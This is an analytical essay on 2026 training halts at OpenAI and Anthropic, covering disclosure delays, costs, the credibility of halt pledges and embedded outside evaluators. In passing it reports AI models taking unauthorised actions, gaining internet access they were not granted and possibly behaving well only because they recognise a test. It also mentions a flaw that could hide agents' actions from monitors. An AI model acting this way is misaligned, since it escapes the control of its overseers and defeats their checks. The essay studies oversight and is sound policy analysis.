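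The copy on KSL's site gives a third date, "September 2", but as the day the research model gained internet access, not the day the halt began. It is probably a misprint for 20 September, and the later Reuters version gives only the month. If "September 2" were correct and the halt began on 20 September, OpenAI would have continued training for 18 days after the model gained access. The best estimate is that the halt ran from 20 September to 1 October, though it would have lasted only six days if Condon's timing were right.

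People also had to wait for the reason. Readers of the Associated Press report in September would have connected the halt with the agents on government websites. Four weeks later, in its account of the restart, OpenAI said the cause was the research model's internet access.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident had prompted the decision. ABC News reported that it was meant to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety". After the summer pauses, Nolan had quoted a post by Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, that said "Next time let's do it proactively", and Anthropic's delay was the first of the four halts that was proactive.

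Anthropic delayed one stage of one model's development and did not have to interrupt a run already under way. Rojas confirms that its current models remained available. Reinforcement learning, research and internal use of existing models could all continue.

But the accompanying staff moves may slow some of that work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, with no date for their return. More than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, are now following them. Many came from the RL and inference teams, so the moves affect more than the postponed pretraining run.

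In the same essay, Amodei argued for going more slowly and did not present the delay as a general halt. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Reports of the delay give only the months. If Anthropic postponed the run to January by almost exactly six weeks, the original date must have been 20 November or later. Amodei's announcement would then have come no more than ten days after the planned start. If the delay is longer, the original date could have been as early as 1 November.

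### How late the public learned

The disclosure lag is the time between the start or end of a halt and the day the company announces it. For the two summer pauses, the companies' announcements give only rough limits on this lag.

| Halt | Start | Start disclosed | Lag | End | End disclosed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two-week RL pause | By 4 August | 18 August | At least 14 days | By 18 August | 18 August | Unknown |
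| OpenAI, largest RL run | Unknown | 18 August | Unknown | Not announced | Not announced | Unknown |
| Anthropic, higher-risk RL environments | Probably late July or early August | 31 August | About 3 to 5 weeks | Mostly by 31 August | 31 August | Unknown |
| OpenAI, September halt | Probably 20 September | 25 September | 5 days | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |
| Anthropic, delayed pretraining | November | 30 November | 0 to 29 days | Planned for January 2027 | Not yet | Not yet |

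The range for Anthropic's summer pause assumes that "several weeks" means at least three and that the company did not stop before it learned of the incidents in July. The 7 August report about Astra is not counted as disclosure of OpenAI's wider RL pause because it concerned work on a single model. If it were counted, the first lag for OpenAI would fall to a few days.

The September halt has the most complete dates. OpenAI disclosed it five days after frontier training stopped. Training resumed six days after that disclosure, but OpenAI took another 22 days to disclose the restart, during which anyone relying on its latest announcement would have thought training was still paused. In total, the public was mistaken about whether training was running on 27 of the 33 days.

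A company can have good reasons to wait before disclosing a halt. It may need to understand an incident first, and publishing details of a security flaw before fixing it would help attackers. These reasons are weaker for delaying the news that a halt has ended. OpenAI could have announced on 1 October that training had resumed and given the technical details later, as it had announced the halt in September before explaining it.

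The delay in disclosure also matters to other developers, because they cannot respond to a halt they don't know about. OpenAI and Anthropic probably both stopped some of their RL during part of August. When OpenAI disclosed its pause, it would have appeared to be losing ground to a company that had not paused any training. If Anthropic had disclosed its own pause at the time, OpenAI would have had less reason to rush to resume training.

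The companies disclosed the two later halts sooner than the first two, after five days in September and at most 29 days in November. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI had little chance of keeping the September halt secret because it was already answering questions about its agents' behaviour on government websites.

By contrast, the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June had almost no disclosure lag, because customers noticed it at once.

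### What the halts cost

Neither company has published a figure for what it lost. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" in August, but these came from all its work to secure its research systems, including the two-week pause. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The higher figure equals about three hours of OpenAI's revenue at its August rate. The estimate leaves out idle chips, engineers' time and any delay to the next model.

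The new safeguards may eventually cost more than the pause. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing used for the inference (running a model) being monitored. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of inference because the model has to attempt so many tasks.

Suppose inference accounts for half the computing in OpenAI's RL and the company monitors all of that inference. Monitoring then adds 10% to the total. With a fixed supply of chips, the company can do 1/1.1, or 91%, as much training. It loses about 33 days' worth of training a year, more than twice the length of the summer pause. After about five months, it would have lost more training to monitoring than it would to a complete two-week stop to RL, or after about ten months if inference made up a quarter of the computing.

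The effect on OpenAI's lead is also uncertain, but the lengths of the two-week pause and the eleven-day halt in September give an upper limit for those two stops. They total 25 days, a little over a quarter of a three-month lead. OpenAI would have lost that much only if all its research had stopped while a rival continued, but much of its research went on, at least during the summer. This limit excludes the largest RL run, which could have reduced the lead more if it stayed on hold for months.

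OpenAI did not visibly lose customers over these halts, since it was turning away new ChatGPT Pro subscribers in September. But a later model might still lose sales because of the halts.

Anthropic's summer pause also came with costs that are hard to attribute to the pause alone. Around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, pretraining researchers took on security work, and product teams stopped developing new features for a time. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security conditions before returning to its usual work. But Nolan reported that the engineers had begun moving in April, three months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, so the company would have paid for at least some of this work without the pause.

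Amodei called the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" by comparing it with the short leads between AI companies. That comparison is sensible, but he also had reason to emphasise the sacrifice, since he was asking lawmakers to limit the whole industry. OpenAI likewise benefited from describing its security work as expensive while people were criticising its handling of the break-in.

Outsiders therefore can't tell from the public evidence whether these halts cost more than the restrictions of the same year. They can estimate what the restrictions cost from product prices and revenue, though with large errors. To do the same for the halts, they would need to know how the company used the idled chips, how many experiments it abandoned and how late its next models will be. The companies did keep their halts narrow, as one would expect if stopping all development would cost them far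 more.

### One day's share price

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise is some evidence that investors did not expect the delay to badly damage the company, but it doesn't show what the delay cost.

To measure the effect of an announcement, economists compare the actual change in price with the change they would have expected without it:

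abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual daily return when the market does not move, and b is how strongly the share responds when the market does. Economists normally estimate both from months of earlier prices. Anthropic had been listed only since 19 November, so there were just six earlier closing prices, too few to estimate either reliably.

Other news could also have moved the price. Nolan reported that, over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread of an Anthropic breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown. But on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Investors who bought shares on 30 November may have been betting on this ability, whatever they thought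 of the delay.

Shares were up about 7% when the market opened, after Amodei had published the essay, and rose roughly another 8% from there by the close. Investors may have needed the day to digest a long essay or may have been reacting to something else.

The probable cost is also too small to see in the share price. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its shares trade at $92. A halt costing $285 million, the figure from the earlier example of a one-month halt with one late launch, would take away 0.03% of the company's value, or less than three cents a share. Even a $10 billion loss would lower the price by only 92 cents, which a rise of more than $14 could easily hide.

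A halt could also benefit shareholders. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If the delay lowered the chance of a serious accident or harsh regulation, investors might reasonably value the company more highly despite the later product launch. They may also have feared a delay longer than six weeks and been relieved. The share price doesn't show which of these reasons applied, and it excludes harms and benefits to people who don't own shares.

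### Who decided when to restart

OpenAI restarted its RL after two weeks in the summer and after about eleven days in September, so these halts were easy to reverse in the technical sense. Both times the company set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. Condon reported that in September OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that could justify a restart after a week or a year.

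OpenAI's experience shows why outsiders might want a say in this decision. A little over a month after it announced that the summer pause was over, a research model again gained access that the company had not authorised. The improvements that satisfied the company in August did not prevent another halt, and OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again. This doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early. The September model may have been working in a different environment, and OpenAI says it contained the incident.

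Outside assessors had found problems in OpenAI's systems too. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had resumed training its frontier models three weeks before the review was published.

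Anthropic also controlled how its summer pause ended. It reopened most of its RL environments while keeping some of the riskier ones closed. This was more cautious than restarting everything on one date, but it made the end of the halt harder to define. Anthropic could accurately say that most RL had resumed and some remained paused, but outsiders had no list of environments and could not tell how much training either statement covered.

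Anthropic has said that it will extend the delay to the pretraining run if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. This lets the company respond to what it learns, but also lets it start the run on time after making very little progress. The decision will be hardest to trust if a rival releases a much better model before then, because Anthropic would then have the most to lose by waiting.

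### What rested on the companies' word

Outsiders had better evidence for some of the incidents than for the halts that followed. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, and Britain's AI Security Institute had watched Claude Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions in a test the institute ran. Two federal agencies also commented on the behaviour of OpenAI's agents on their websites. The public account of the research model's internet access in September, however, came from OpenAI.

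Once a company said it had stopped training, the public had to trust it about almost everything else. Nobody outside the company could confirm which runs had stopped, whether similar work continued under another name, or when the chips returned to their earlier tasks. In August, the White House knew of OpenAI's plan to delay Astra because OpenAI had disclosed it. The disclosure made a false statement riskier for the company but did not verify what it said.

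There are still good reasons to think the halts took place. If a company announced a halt but kept the same runs going, hundreds of employees would probably notice, and the company would risk one of them exposing it. Many of them care about the subject. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary.

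Anthropic's summer disclosure is also believable because it was embarrassing. The company had recently said that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, so inventing one would have weakened its own argument. No similar reasoning supports a company's claims about the exact scope of a halt. Employees working on one run may not know what is happening on others, and a company can make a real but small stop sound much larger.

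Both companies had an incentive to announce a halt but keep it narrow. Nolan thought they were competing to appear the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave. Mills and Sabin similarly noted that both companies had adopted the milder word "pacing" and that neither was stopping. "Pacing" can mean anything from closing a few RL environments to postponing a new generation of models.

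Steven Adler called for predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading developers. The later halts made pacing somewhat more predictable. OpenAI disclosed its September stop while it was still under way, and in November Anthropic gave a minimum length and an expected restart date. But neither company had told its rivals in advance, and the halts did not apply across the industry. They also did not become much easier to verify. Reporters will know to ask Anthropic in January whether pretraining has begun, but without outside evaluators they will have to rely on the company's answer.

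## How far a promise to halt can be believed

A halt promise is a developer's published statement that it will stop development under stated conditions. The developer makes the promise when stopping costs it nothing, but has to keep it later, perhaps years later, when stopping may cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Promises that are easier to make than to keep

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to release his victim. The victim would gladly promise not to identify him, but both know that the victim will have no reason to stay silent once he is free, so the promise doesn't help. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then reveal it if the victim talked, which makes the victim's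 promise easier to believe.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that well-meaning governments face a similar difficulty. Suppose a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them. People expect this, so they ignore the announcement. The government meant what it said, but its best choice changed once the houses existed. Kydland and Prescott suggested making policies slow to change, for example by having new rules take effect only after two years.

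A developer's promise to halt can win over recruits and regulators straight away. But by the time a dangerous model exists, the company has paid for the training and rivals may be only a few months behind, so even managers who made the promise sincerely may think it best to continue.

### When keeping the promise pays

A developer that cares only about its own costs and benefits will keep its word if:

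cost of halting ≤ p × F + B

Here p is the chance that outsiders detect a breach, and F is the penalty the company would then face, including fines and the loss of customers and staff. B is what the company expects to gain from halting, such as a lower chance of a ruinous accident. The same test applies to a promise to restrict a model, with the cost of the restriction on the left side.

The table applies it to the cost figures from the earlier examples. It assumes that a detected breach costs the company $2 billion and that keeping the promise brings the company $100 million in benefits. The chance of detection is higher for a public sale than for secret training because a public sale is easier to notice.

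| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Chance of detection | p × F + B | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a new model for three months | $675 million | 95% | $2.0 billion | Keeps it |
| Halt for six weeks, one later model late | $430 million | 20% | $500 million | Keeps it |
| Halt for three months, one later model late | $855 million | 20% | $500 million | Breaks it |
| The same three-month halt, better detection | $855 million | 50% | $1.1 billion | Keeps it |
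| Halt for three months, three later models late | $2.2 billion | 100% | $2.1 billion | Breaks it |

With these numbers, outsiders can believe a promise of a short halt even though they would probably never discover a breach, but they can't believe a promise of a very expensive halt even if they are certain to discover one.

The penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. California's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to change any result in the table, so almost all of F has to come from people who choose to punish the company by leaving it or refusing to deal with it.

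The promise only makes a difference when the cost of halting is larger than B, because if B is larger, the company would have halted anyway.

A developer's third choice is to withdraw the promise openly before it has to keep it. Suppose that doing so would cost the company $300 million in lost trust. Since halting brings it $100 million in benefits, it will then withdraw any promise that costs more than $400 million to keep. That includes every promise in the table, even the promise to withhold a model. Better detection does not help, because the company isn't hiding anything. Outsiders can therefore be confident that a restriction is in force today but have little reason to think it will last.

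### Where a halt promise can fail

A promise to halt can fail in three ways. The company may never declare that its condition for halting has been met, it may declare this but not halt, or it may halt but resume too early.

Suppose that when a model is dangerous, there is a 40% chance that the company declares it dangerous, an 80% chance that it then halts, and a 70% chance that the halt lasts long enough. The promise would then work in about 22% of such cases. If the company always halted after declaring a model dangerous, this would rise only to 28%, while doubling the chance of a declaration would raise it to 45%.

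A promise to halt over misalignment is probably most likely to fail because the developer never declares that the condition for halting has been met. Testers can find out whether a model would be dangerous in the hands of attackers by asking it to do the dangerous thing and seeing if it succeeds. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity works this way, and in September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Misalignment is harder to test because it concerns what a model would do if it had the opportunity, and a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Even clear misbehaviour has several possible explanations. Anthropic, for example, attributed Mythos 5's unauthorised actions to a belief that it was in a simulation.

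The thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework measure what a model can do, not whether it is misaligned, so a deceptive model with modest abilities would not trigger the instruction to halt. The threshold for AI self-improvement comes closest to covering misalignment, since part of its purpose is to protect human control. A company can reach it by building a "superhuman research-scientist agent", a description open to dispute, or by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI could therefore declare that it had met the second condition only after months of acceleration.

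The people who judge this evidence work for the company that would have to stop. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the internal group that reviews safeguards can recommend anything from approving a deployment to requesting further evaluation. Ambiguous evidence can therefore lead to more tests while training continues. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

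Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on its safety policy and led the rewriting of it. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities, because the old policy would otherwise have required a pause or slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. But he supports the company and had little reason to invent the problem, so his first-hand account is unusually good evidence that a promise to halt can distort the assessment meant to trigger the halt.

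On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to argue that it had addressed the risks from misalignment. Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so the public got much of what it would have got if Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in a new version of its policy.

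By contrast, Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 without being sure that its models needed them, and OpenAI declared Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Both decisions were about misuse, and both companies had safeguards that let them carry on. These cases don't show that a developer would be as forthcoming if the only adequate response were to stop.

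### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards required for models of a given capability. Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to comply (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The pledge therefore covered both halting development and restricting deployment. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones largely blank, expecting to fill them in as it learned more.

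The pledge always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

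Many people still understood the pledge as firm, partly because Anthropic's employees talked about it that way. Mowshowitz quotes a discussion in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic scolded someone for doubting that the policy stated when the company would pause. Hubinger has since explained that the comment described the policy's conditions for pausing and did not promise that they would never change. But Oliver Habryka, a persistent critic of the company, reports that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them "to a mast". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, agrees that many staff made the commitment sound too ironclad and that this showed poor judgement.

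The pledge had some effect while it lasted. Karnofsky believes that without something very like it, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This work required many teams to cooperate, and a public deadline backed by management gave them a reason to do so. Anthropic found the work feasible at a reasonable cost. A promise to halt can therefore improve safety even if the company never halts, provided the safeguards it requires are feasible.

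On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic changed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference to the risks that level 3 was meant to address. That may be right, but a company that can change its security requirements just before they fall due is much less likely to have to pause.

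### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic divided its safety measures into those it would carry out regardless of what its rivals did and those it recommended for the whole industry. The second group included the most demanding measures, such as protecting models from theft by the most capable governments. The company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

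Anthropic replaced the pledge with the regular risk reports described earlier and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it grades its own progress. One goal is to keep comprehensive records of its AI development and search them for signs of misbehaviour by staff or models. Anthropic tries not to weaken goals just because it has failed to meet them, but missing one does not oblige it to stop anything.

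Two narrower promises to delay development remained in version 3.0. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under the first, Anthropic would delay development and deployment if it had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, but it could end the delay earlier if it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Under the second, it would delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk and that its own precautions fell short of theirs.

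Neither promise is likely to apply often. Leads are short and the best models are often private, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The second promise requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors. In the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one company has weak safeguards, Anthropic did not promise to delay.

In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification gives outsiders nothing to rely on.

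### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It says that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful company loses the ability to research the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

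This argument is much stronger for misuse than for misalignment. If a rival already sells a model that can help attackers, withholding an equally able one does little to stop them. But a rival's misaligned model does not make a second one harmless. If each has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, training the second raises the total risk from 1% to almost 2%. Anthropic could still be right that continuing development lets it reduce other dangers by more than this, but it would have to show that.

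Anthropic's second reason was that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky expected this uncertainty to last a long time. A company that stopped alone during it might seem to be raising a false alarm.

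The third reason was cost. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the expected level 4 and 5 requirements within about two years except by pausing, potentially for years, or by prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. The research organisation RAND has called its highest security standard "currently not possible". A halt that long would cost far more than any in the table above, and no realistic loss of reputation would make a company carry it out, so Anthropic would almost certainly have refused to keep its promise.

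### The critics and the price of withdrawal

Many critics accept that the old pledge was unworkable. Habryka thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon it and should never have published it, but that people should hold the company to account for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but argues that it will make future promises harder to believe between companies and between companies and governments. People had made career decisions and withheld criticism because of the pledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing sceptic of AI companies, could recall almost no case of one promising to do something safe and expensive later and then doing it.

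Williams and Freund were less worried. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer openness to a promise the company would not keep. But they think the pledge made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and they fear that other developers will copy the retreat but not the new reports. They add that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have made less demanding commitments unconditionally, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

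That last suggestion meets the test well. The company will probably keep a promise that requires little sacrifice, and outsiders can hold it to account if it doesn't.

The timing of the change is harder to defend. According to Thomas, many Anthropic employees could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, more than a year before the public heard about it. Meanwhile, people outside the company were still relying on the old pledge. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only has to publish a new policy by the day it takes effect. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay would be too long for such a fast-moving field, but even three months' notice would have let staff, customers and governments object before Anthropic withdrew the pledge.

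Withdrawing its promise to halt does not seem to have hurt Anthropic's business much. Its revenue kept growing very quickly in the months that followed. The company may have lost recruits or goodwill that revenue doesn't measure, and a secret breach might have hurt it more. Still, other developers will have noticed that Anthropic could withdraw the industry's best-known halt promise with so little apparent damage to its business.

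### OpenAI's rival clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception of its own that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that critics accused OpenAI of already lowering its standards to release models faster.

The clause makes OpenAI's promise depend on its least careful serious competitor. Suppose OpenAI has five rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of releasing such a system in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 41%, so OpenAI could use the exception in about two years out of five. It must remain more protective than the rival, but that requires little if the rival has hardly any safeguards. If several companies adopt the same exception, a single careless release can weaken all their promises.

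OpenAI must give public notice when it changes its requirements, so outsiders will at least know about the change. Like Anthropic's argument, OpenAI's judgement that the change adds no meaningful risk will be easier to justify for misuse than for misalignment.

Both companies have also moved to revise their rules just as those rules were about to matter. Anthropic replaced its policy two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a threshold had been reached. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, and announced eleven days later that it would revise its framework. Axios connected OpenAI's revision to models "approaching or reaching" the framework's thresholds. Some revision at that point is natural, because a company learns most about a rule's flaws when it has to apply it. But that is also when the company has the strongest reason to weaken the rule,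 so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a revision is meant to fix a flaw or to loosen the restriction.

### Halts without a clear promise

Both companies later halted some of their training in 2026 anyway. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. Whether the halts disprove his prediction depends on why the companies stopped.

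OpenAI's August halt comes closest to carrying out a published promise. OpenAI said it paused partly because early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the two-week pause had begun by 4 August, before OpenAI made its provisional judgement about Astra, and ended before the formal one on 1 September. Some Astra training continued in secure environments in August, which would comply with the framework if OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not say the framework required the pause. It wrote that it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet higher standards.

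The other halts look like case-by-case decisions. OpenAI attributed its September halt to a research model's internet access, not to a capability threshold. Anthropic no longer had a general pledge to halt when it stopped some RL in the summer and delayed pretraining in November.

If the August halt fulfilled a promise, outsiders have some reason to use OpenAI's framework to predict what it will do next. If all the halts were discretionary, they are evidence of how the companies' current managers will act when a halt is short and an incident has just embarrassed them, but little evidence of how a company would handle a halt that might last a year. It is more likely that the halts were discretionary, because a company that had to repair its security anyway may well have gained more from a two-week stop than it lost, and would then have stopped without a promise.

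The company that had dropped its pledge and the company that still had one each halted twice. Two companies are far too few to measure the effect of a pledge, but these events give no sign that having one made a company more likely to halt.

Mowshowitz offered to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". A six-week delay to one pretraining run, with other research continuing, probably does not meet that condition. If Anthropic extended the delay for several months while a rival overtook it, sceptics would have a much better reason to change their minds.

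### What a costly halt reveals

The best argument for trusting a halt more than a restriction is that a halt usually costs the developer more. Michael Spence explained the principle in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A difficult degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it too costly to earn. James Fearon applied similar reasoning to governments in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government can tie its hands by making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon, or it can sink costs by doing something expensive, such as mobilising troops. A promise to halt is an attempt to tie a company's hands, but Anthropic showed how easily a company can free itself from such a promise. An actual halt sinks costs that the company can't recover by changing its policy later.

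Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $500 million to a developer. Even a developer with no interest in safety would then carry out the six-week halt in the table, which costs $430 million, but not the three-month halt, which costs $855 million. A developer that carries out the longer halt must expect at least $355 million in other benefits from stopping, and one likely reason is that it is concerned about the model.

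Under this argument, however, a response reveals more about the developer when it costs more, and not every halt is expensive. In the same example, withholding a new model for three months costs $675 million, so it reveals more than the six-week halt. Withdrawing an established model for three months costs $1.5 billion and reveals more than either halt. The 2026 halts were short and partial, and their cost is unknown.

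A halt also has to be verified before it can work as a signal, since a company that never stopped can claim the same sacrifice. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI describes its pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. That is plausible, but a developer could say this whether or not it was true.

Even a verified and expensive halt may not persuade people that the danger is real. Williams and Freund thought a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of serious risk and could have spurred others to act. Karnofsky expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would make the company look deluded and encourage its rivals. Karnofsky added that a company proposing a general slowdown is more convincing when it is winning, and a company that halts for long gives up that position. Both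 views can be partly right, because a halt shows how worried a company is but not whether its worry is justified.

### Believing the action and believing the motive

An outsider can be sure that a company has stopped training and still doubt its explanation. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, collected online reactions to OpenAI's August halt. Some people suspected the halt was marketing. One wondered whether "paused for safety" would become developers' standard explanation for training runs that had gone badly, and 刘 noted that outsiders would struggle to tell such a run from a real safety pause.

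OpenAI's finances give reasons both to believe and to doubt a promise to halt. 刘 reported that the company's revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion and some shareholders were disappointed. A company under that pressure has a strong reason not to delay its models, which makes a voluntary halt more impressive. But if its models are late anyway, it also has a strong reason to want a respectable explanation, and a voluntary halt would provide one.

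A company's motive for halting training matters less to a rival deciding whether it can risk slowing down, because the rival mainly needs to know that training has stopped and for how long. The motive matters much more to a government deciding whether to leave the next such decision to the company. If the company really halted because a run failed, it will restart when its engineers have fixed the run, even if they have learned nothing about alignment.

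How a company uses its staff and chips during a halt gives some indication of its motive. A developer covering for a technical failure would probably keep its best people on the failed run. Anthropic instead moved staff to safety work when it delayed its next pretraining run. That run had not begun, so the delay could not have been hiding a failure in it. The company might still have been waiting for chips or data, and outsiders would need to see its internal plans from before the announcement to rule that out.

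## Ways to make a halt checkable from outside

An outside check can make a company's promise to halt easier to believe by raising the chance that someone detects a breach, raising the penalty for one, or reducing what the company loses if it halts, so that it has less reason to cheat.

A claim to have halted is easier to check than most safety claims because a company can state it precisely, naming the run, the date it stopped and the work that continues. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because they are far too "high-level and imprecise" for anyone to confirm or disprove. A company can't be as precise about whether restarting is safe, so this objection still applies to the decision to restart.

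### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In September, Amodei called such evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release, too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face break-in. Such testing also couldn't verify a halt, because outsiders can't tell from a finished model when its training stopped and started.

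Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They do not see customer data, legally privileged information or, in most cases, the design of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

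METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in predefined categories and has the final say on what falls into them. METR may always state how much access it had.

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is much narrower. It consists of separate projects by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

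| Evaluator | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with most internal tools and systems | Its own findings, minus information in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction requests |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved copies from one large RL run | Its own findings, subject to redaction and delay |
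| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts for six weeks | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

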